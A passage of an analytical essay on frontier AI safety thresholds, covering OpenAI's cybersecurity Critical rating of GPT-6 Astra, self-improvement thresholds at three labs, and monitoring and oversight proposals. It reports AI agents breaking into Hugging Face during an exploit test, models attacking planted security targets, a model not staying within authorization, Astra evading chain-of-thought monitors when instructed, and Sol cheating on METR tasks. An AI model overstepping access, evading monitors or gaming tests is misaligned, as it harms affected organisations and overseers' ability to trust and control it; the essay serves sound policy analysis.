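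OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's former footnote on the same situation.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also objected to the word "automating", because AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it replaces them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which the company wrote before it had rated any model High, partly addresses this objection. It includes in High models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, as well as models that can develop zero-day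 exploits against well-defended systems.

However, this reading brings High closer to Critical. A model is High if it can break into one well-defended system with a new exploit. Critical differs mainly in requiring the model to do this to "many" hardened systems and "without human intervention".

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It did so as a precaution, much as Anthropic protected Opus 4 before establishing that this was necessary. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI uses to comply with Californian and European law, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were. The framework also repeats the Critical definition almost word for word as the highest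 of three risk tiers, so wording from a voluntary policy now also serves a legal purpose.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused any internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

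OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company initially restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. On 5 November, it released a specialized model for finding and exploiting flaws to vetted customers only, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

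### The evidence for Critical

By August, OpenAI's models did so well on the tests it had used for High that the tests were no longer informative. Astra then got a perfect score on a harder test, ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known browser flaws into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different old flaw and used that.

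OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and also found and used two unknown flaws. Finding those two is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, since Astra couldn't have memorized flaws that nobody had reported.

In the most relevant tests, Astra attacked widely used software while OpenAI's experts watched. The experts could intervene for safety but couldn't suggest ideas or point out promising places to look. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened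 operating system in less than 12 hours.

These results fit "without human intervention" well but "many" less well, because OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail. The security company Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware, and the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

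Two careful readers could apply the same definition to Astra and disagree, since an outsider who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have left it at High. OpenAI may still have been right, because one success is stronger evidence than many failures, and OpenAI's own tests let up to 64 subagents work together for more than a day.

The definition has no number for "many", no list of critical systems and no standard for "hardened". OpenAI also withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into. That is sensible while the flaws may still be unpatched, but it means outsiders can't check how well defended the products were. Stelling and colleagues' complaint about vague commitments applies here too.

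A definition that is easier to check might require a model to produce working exploits for the current versions of at least five of ten named products, within 48 hours and without human input. Independent testers could then reach the same answer. But the list would need frequent updating, and a developer might, deliberately or not, train its models to do unusually well or badly on those ten products. Some vagueness is therefore probably useful.

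Later evidence doesn't fully settle the meaning of "many" either, because it covers a large number of flaws in only two systems. CNA reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and helped write exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

### Attacks without a person

The scarcity of skilled attackers limits the number of difficult attacks. A model that needs no help removes that limit. To see whether the hazard jumps at that point, suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model succeeds at each independently with probability p, and any failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing is then p^32.

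| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

As in the earlier example of ten-step problems, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in the final result. The curve gets steeper until p reaches 1, but it is smooth, and no point along it is a natural place to set a threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. If every step were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 30% completion rate would correspond to about 96.3% success per step and a 60% rate to about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step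 would double the completion rate.

Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the later one's favour nearly one time in five.

The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. Under the formula, a model that succeeded at each step 95.3% of the time would average 16 steps and finish about one attempt in five. A model that always completed the first half and then always got stuck would also average 16 steps, but it would never finish. You can't tell from the average alone whether a model is close to succeeding or lacks an essential skill.

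Some targets are also easier than others. If a model succeeds at 99% of steps on half its targets and 90% on the rest, its average is 94.5%, and the formula gives it a 16% chance of finishing an attack. It would actually finish about 38% of its attacks, because it would complete most of those on the easier targets.

Retries matter even more. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of finishing if it gets one try per step, but about a 77% chance if it gets three independent tries. In a simulation, a failed try may have no consequences, but on a real network it can alert the defenders, who may then change the system or lock the attacker out.

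Human help has a similar effect. If a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, a person who can repair a single failure raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 52%. So a model below the Critical threshold, working with a competent criminal, can be as effective in a single attack as a much better model working alone. This supports the critics' concern about the word "automating".

The better argument for drawing the line at full autonomy is that one expert can support more attacks as the model needs less help. If a person fixes every failed step, a 32-step attack needs 32 × (1 − p) interventions on average, where p is the chance that a step succeeds. An expert who can make 16 interventions a day can support 10 attacks a day at 95% per step, 50 at 99%, and 500 at 99.9%. As the need for help approaches zero, the expert's time stops limiting the number of attacks, and computing power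 and the supply of vulnerable targets become the constraints. Full autonomy is therefore a meaningful threshold, though most of the increase in danger comes before a model reaches it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, when they were supposed to be taking a test of their ability to write exploits.

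OpenAI has said that Astra, the first model it placed at Critical, was not involved in the intrusion, and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. So no model in the intrusion had an official level above High. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unreleased model, which may have had no formal level at the time because OpenAI normally assigns one shortly before deployment.

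The damage was far below what OpenAI calls severe harm, so it doesn't show that the Critical threshold was too high. But a High model can, by definition, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, so it was foreseeable that one could break into an ordinary company. OpenAI had also warned, in the framework's entry for High, that such a model might get past its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring if it could also act autonomously for a long time.

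The main weakness was where the safeguards applied. At High, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before an outside release, and protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. A test in a research environment is arguably neither an outside release nor large-scale internal use. Based on later experiments, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. If so, it already had adequate protection but was not using it where it was needed.

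OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it thought were the riskiest, and did not monitor every run with tools. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said more bluntly that the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

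Capability tests are also unusually risky in themselves. To avoid underestimating an attacker, OpenAI's framework has testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available tools. This setup is more dangerous than what ordinary customers get, and testers run it before anyone knows which capability level the model has reached. If a policy requires strong safeguards only after the results are in, the test itself is underprotected.

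OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. This adds a third trigger, well below Critical. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to attack the operating system, but a model that already had a working exploit could do a lot of damage within the hour.

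ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but held it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says this was to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorized it to do.

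The concern behind this decision was the new model's propensity, or how likely it is to do something harmful when nobody has asked it to. A capability threshold can't explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, and the framework has no level above that.

Suppose one model can break into a certain system in 20% of attempts and tries to do so, without permission, in 10% of its tasks. A stronger model succeeds in 70% of attempts but tries in only 0.1% of tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the weaker model causes 200 break-ins and the stronger one 7. But if a criminal gets past the safeguards and orders an attack, how often the model would try on its own hardly matters, and the stronger model is three and a half times as likely to succeed. A capability threshold is therefore well suited to misuse, but for a model acting on its own, it leaves out how often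 the model tries to cause harm.

OpenAI's framework takes propensity into account when assessing safeguards. A company can argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, or because it lacks access to the channels through which it could do harm. A model's capability determines how much protection it needs, and its behaviour is part of the evidence that the protection is good enough. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore fail the safeguards assessment even if it was no better at hacking than its predecessor.

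A test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident shows how far a model's ability to hack can diverge from its propensity to do so. The test gave models very hard tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether they would attack those instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, although it is much better at hacking.

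That is encouraging, but a perfect record in a limited number of tests doesn't rule out occasional failures. If a model behaved well in 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, or about 300 failures in 10,000 similar tasks. In a much broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but the number was still far from zero. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI updated the system card to note that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

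Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Testers can check for this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

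It would therefore be hard to make a propensity threshold as firm as a capability threshold could be, because a single working exploit proves that a model can write one, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that it will always behave well. Anthropic had a similar problem ruling out dangerous capabilities in its weapons tests. The problem is worse here because a model's behaviour can depend on whether its input suggests that it is being observed.

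### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, it said it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment, and to reflect more capable models and the environments they work in.

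The delay matters because the 2025 version doesn't describe the safeguards and security controls that the Critical standard requires. It requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate ones. Stelling and colleagues criticize this sort of deferral because outsiders can't assess a safeguard before it's needed if nobody has described it.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and allowed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Four days later, it formally declared Astra Critical.

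Whether this satisfied the framework depends on what counts as having "specified" a standard. OpenAI publicly described many of its new measures, including stronger isolation, encryption of model files and monitoring of all Astra's work with tools. On a generous reading, those measures were the missing standard, and work could continue wherever they were in place. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written a general standard to apply to the model. The framework's text supports either reading, and OpenAI decided which one to follow.

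OpenAI has since added requirements that don't depend on a model's level. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, sets out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run goes ahead, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November it was also running frontier training without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

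OpenAI has also given four outside organizations access to its internal systems. Their first projects concern alignment and monitoring, so the organizations won't necessarily provide a second opinion on whether a model is High or Critical.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. That month it separately proposed industry-wide capability limits, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It was still using the old levels when it rated GPT-6 Cyber. Critical is the highest level, so a successor would not cross another cybersecurity threshold, however much more dangerous it was.

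## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI's framework also tracks the ability to improve AI itself, which harms nobody directly. The worry is that faster AI research would leave people less time to deal with AI's other risks. Suppose a company tests its models for dangerous abilities every six months. If research goes five times as fast as normal, each round of tests has to catch what would normally be two and a half years' worth of new abilities.

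Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for this ability, but they put them in different places.

### Three definitions

Anthropic has changed its definition several times. In October 2024, it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this into a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically speed up progress. In version 3.0 of the policy, the test was instead whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

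Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would have expected, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

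Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times as much algorithmic efficiency, or nine times as much "effective" compute. A year at double the rate would bring 81 times as much. Algorithmic progress would likely have to more than double to reach that rate, because automated researchers can't easily make more chips. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

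The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage cut progress without AI's help from 1 unit a year to 0.6, and AI doubled that to 1.2, progress would be only 20% faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, but if the shortage ended, the pace could jump to 2 units a year without any improvement in the models.

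OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and hasn't changed them since April 2025. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this by either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress fast enough to produce a generation of improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

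Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which replaced a September 2025 version, sets its thresholds for AI research at the point where a model's abilities could, if badly managed, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks".

| Developer | Lower level | Upper level | What the upper level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None at present | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and delay if Anthropic has a clear lead |
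| OpenAI | An able engineering assistant for every researcher | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation | Research ability that could weaken society's control of AI risks | Security for the weights, and safeguards before release or high-risk internal use |

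The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's upper level halts development, while Google DeepMind doesn't require its deployment safeguards for further development. If the danger is that progress outruns oversight, safeguards that start at deployment may come too late, because a model can speed up research inside the company without being released. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by extending its deployment safeguards to high-risk internal use.

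### Where a real break could come from

Suppose that one unit of progress makes AI systems better at research, and that they go on to produce r further units. Those units lead to r × r more, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

| Further progress per unit (r) | Total progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 | No finite value |

If r is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the process fades out, whereas at r = 1 it continues indefinitely. The change at r = 1 would be a real discontinuity, much like the one in a nuclear chain reaction. It is a better candidate for a natural threshold than anything used to justify the threshold of 10^25 operations.

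In this simple model, Anthropic's doubling corresponds to an r of 0.5 and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up to 0.8. Both are below the break, but the time between each threshold and the break depends on how fast r rises. If r rises by 0.1 a year, Anthropic's threshold comes five years before the break and OpenAI's two. If r rises by 0.1 a *month*, OpenAI's threshold comes two months before the break. OpenAI's definition requires the speed-up to last for "several" months, so the break could come before OpenAI had established that the model was Critical.

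An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, similarly objects that about three years' worth of progress could build up before the threshold applies. That estimate is about right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the normal pace is 35 months of progress, but three months would yield only 15. OpenAI's other test, the superhuman research agent, is meant to be met earlier, but it is harder to tell when that has happened.

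### Is the doubling a safety margin?

A doubling in the pace of progress looks like a comfortable margin only if the company measures the pace after it has settled. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress in every round, and AI adds r times the previous round's total. If r is 0.5, progress per round goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. If r is 1, it goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and keeps rising. A company that sees its pace double could therefore have reached a stable new pace or be one round into an acceleration with no limit. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, because the company can act on a doubling it expects and has to consider whether the trend will accelerate.

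I doubt Anthropic chose the doubling as a calculated margin. In its policy, Anthropic doesn't derive the doubling from any estimate of feedback, and says the threshold should capture the "onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which sounds more like the start of the dangerous process than a point well before it. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would be less necessary if the doubling were already meant as an early warning. And if both companies had worked backwards from the break, it would be surprising for Anthropic to arrive at two and OpenAI at five.

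A threshold of two is still defensible. It is far enough from ordinary variation that people would probably notice it, and in the simple model it leaves some room before a possible break. But two is a convention that happens to leave this room, and nobody has calculated how much room a company needs.

### An estimate of the feedback

The value of r matters more than where either company set its threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the strength of this feedback. The lead author works at METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own.

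AI progress at a company is in self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep accelerating even after the company stopped adding researchers and chips. This is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

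Their condition, in simplified form, multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold rise in training compute goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition is then

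1 × s × 6.5 > 1, or s > 0.15,

where s is the extra research effort per point. There is a simple way to see why. It takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency to gain one point on the index. If that point makes research more than 15% more productive, the company gets back more than it put in. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

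Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real value by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude in a survey about Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. That is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

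This finding doesn't imply that progress is below Anthropic's doubling. Let h be the growth in research effort from extra people and chips, and g the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If better AI adds r × g to the growth in effort, and the return to research is 1, then

g = h + r × g, so g = h/(1 − r).

By the same formula, 9% per point gives an r of about 0.6, so algorithmic progress would eventually run at about 2.5 times the pace it would have without the feedback. Ruling out self-sustaining acceleration therefore doesn't rule out a doubling. This doesn't mean Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, which concerns total progress, including the part that comes from compute.

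The true r is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures uplift on people's tasks, and people's work is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If each input's share of the cost reflects how much it contributes, four times as much labour gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as much research effort. That implies 3% per point, an r of about 0.2 and a long-run pace of about 1.2 times normal.

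### Objections from both sides

The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate for pre-training. A newer estimate, which covers the whole development process, is tenfold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, this would lower the required value from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing tenfold a year and efficiency only threefold, the required value rises to about 32%.

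The 9% is also an average, so the recent value could be much higher. If each of the first eight points made research 1% more productive, each of the last eight would have to add about 18% to reach the same fourfold total. In that case, the feedback would already be above the break. Nobody has data good enough to rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the return to capability has probably been increasing.

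The main argument against an acceleration is that research needs more than intelligence. Developers usually test new ideas with experiments that use a lot of compute, and some algorithms may only be useful in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which a better algorithm helps only until it outgrows the available compute. Automated researchers could then discover a great deal, but the developer couldn't use most of it until it had more chips.

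AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two parts that each take half of the compute. If AI makes one part ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55%. Even if that part needs no compute, the total is still 50%, so improving it can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt". It could look like a dramatic acceleration for a few months and then stop, in which case a company that paused because of it would have responded to a false alarm.

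Progress could also accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but not on messier ones. Anthropic's threshold depends on aggregate capabilities, so whether it was crossed would depend on how the company weighted the two kinds of task. Faster progress on the easily checked tasks would still be enough for AI to keep speeding up AI research, because improvements to algorithms are fairly easy to check.

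### How Anthropic judges the line

Automated tests of research ability have become less useful as models have reached top scores on them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but do poorly at complex debugging. So a model can pass most of the available tests without being able to replace a researcher.

In February 2026, when the entry-level threshold was still in force, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company admitted that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic had taken the same approach with the weapons safeguards for Opus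 4, and it worked here for the same reason, which is that a report is much less burdensome than a pause.

With the tests saturated, Anthropic's system cards have relied on surveys of its staff. Employees see the model doing real research, which no benchmark reproduces, but they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with fourfold at Anthropic. Some of that gap may be real, since Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and probably more practice with it. A controlled study in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, which is a good reason to treat any self-report with caution.

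In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but the company has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index relies on the judgement of the systems it measures.

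### Why the indicators disagree

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose people do 100 research tasks a month and AI takes over 26 of them completely. If people's time is the only constraint, they can do about 35% more work in total (100/74), which is well short of a doubling. But if people still do all 100 tasks and AI leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is again 26% (35/135), but no one has saved any time. The effect on progress then depends on whether the extra 35 tasks were worth doing.

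Figures for code output track research progress even less closely. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code its engineers merged each day had risen about eightfold since 2024. If a project needs four weeks of programming and six weeks of running experiments and deciding what to do next, programming eight times as fast shortens it from ten weeks to six and a half, a speedup of only about one and a half times. Lines of code are also a poor measure of programming, because a model can easily write more than the job needs.

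Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If so, AI does three-quarters of the work, measured in days. But a day spent trying minor variations of an experiment is worth less than a day spent working out which experiment to run, and both kinds of work may have to wait for the same chips.

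A small share of tasks can also understate a model's effect on the pace of research. A model that did 1% of the tasks could double the pace if that 1% included an idea that halved the cost of training. The shares of code and tasks describe how research gets done, while Anthropic's second test and OpenAI's speed-up concern how fast it goes. A company could greatly change how it does research without getting much faster.

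The speed of AI progress is more closely tied to the hazard than the share of research tasks that AI does, but a company has to train several models before it can be confident that the trend in speed has changed. The task share is available much earlier and would be a reasonable trigger for closer monitoring, provided nobody treated it as an estimate of the speed.

### A model on both sides of the line

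METR's time horizon is probably the best-known independent measure of these abilities. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR published its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

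In eight-hour days, the horizon ranges from about a day and a half of work, if every instance of cheating counts as a failure, to nearly seven weeks, if every instance counts as a success. Neither scoring rule is obviously right, because a researcher can't use an answer that only fools the scoring program, but a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

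The critique of OpenAI's threshold proposes halting development when the METR horizon passes two months, or about 350 hours at 40 hours a week. Sol's lowest figure is about a thirtieth of that, but "more than 270" hours could mean a value above it. So even with a clear numerical limit and an outside organization doing the measuring, neither OpenAI nor a regulator could have proved which side of the limit Sol was on. The outcome would have depended on whether OpenAI had to prove that Sol was below the limit or the regulator had to prove that it was above.

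### Who checks

All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their research thresholds. There is good reason to rely partly on their own records. When a company tests a model for weapons-related abilities, it has to worry that attackers will work harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous ability. But Google DeepMind says it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is useful evidence of what its models can do. An outsider with access only to the finished model would learn much less.

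The same fact makes independent checks more important, since the company holds nearly all the evidence and may have to stop work depending on how it interprets that evidence. The critique of OpenAI's threshold notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without any external evaluators. It also says OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement", so an outsider would have trouble checking the speed-up even with full access. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's latest revision, calls the new governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgement.

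Anthropic requires outside review of models over the research threshold only if the public version of the risk report leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. The weakness is that this automatic review begins only after Anthropic concludes that a model is over the threshold, so it can't catch the most important mistake, which is wrongly concluding that a model is not over it. A review requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could catch that mistake.

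OpenAI proposed international technical standards in September 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), these would include common measures of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. OpenAI doesn't intend the standards as a licensing system or a requirement for approval before release. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying in the same proposal that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". A common measure would let outsiders test that claim, and would make it harder for companies to choose the indicators that suit them.

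Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. They could examine the relevant records, though InfoCom notes that there is still no agreement on basic standards for such evaluations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure and share several things, with priority given to the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between staff and different uses of compute, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

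They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the answers were 10%, 60% and 90%, compute would be the main constraint, and a model that did the work of many more researchers would speed up progress only modestly. If the answer for twice the researchers rose to 60% over the following year, that would be a reason to look much more closely, even if the pace of progress hadn't yet changed.

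## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Rival companies might be able to use such limits to decide when to stop. They can't use a survey of research managers for that, though one company might learn from a survey that its progress is about to speed up. Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a wider plan in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

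### What OpenAI would require

The plan's first principle is to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's reason is that people might lose control of a system they couldn't understand, even if it had exactly the goals its makers intended. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The second principle would require a developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

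OpenAI would base those thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, because more capable models have been harder to monitor. Pachocki suggests that developers stay at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.

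OpenAI's plan would require a developer that reached a limit to stop until it had made its case, whereas passing Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations doesn't require a developer to stop. A false alarm might delay the developer by a month if good monitors already existed, or by years if nobody knew how to build them.

The case would presumably rest on tests, such as whether a monitor catches sabotage that testers have told a model to attempt. But Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing evaluations and current auditing methods to become less effective. The same test results would then be weaker evidence about more capable models, which are the ones the threshold is meant for.

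OpenAI's post gives no figure for any limit, no timetable and no standard for "sufficient". It also doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more definite about enforcement, and suggested that an international authority should inspect any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It also floated an agreed cap on how fast capabilities could grow each year.

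### Amodei's thresholds

Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a few hours before OpenAI's post. He thinks a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down. The fifth principle, which is the closest to OpenAI's plan, would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain capability level without meeting the matching safety and security standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The fourth would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

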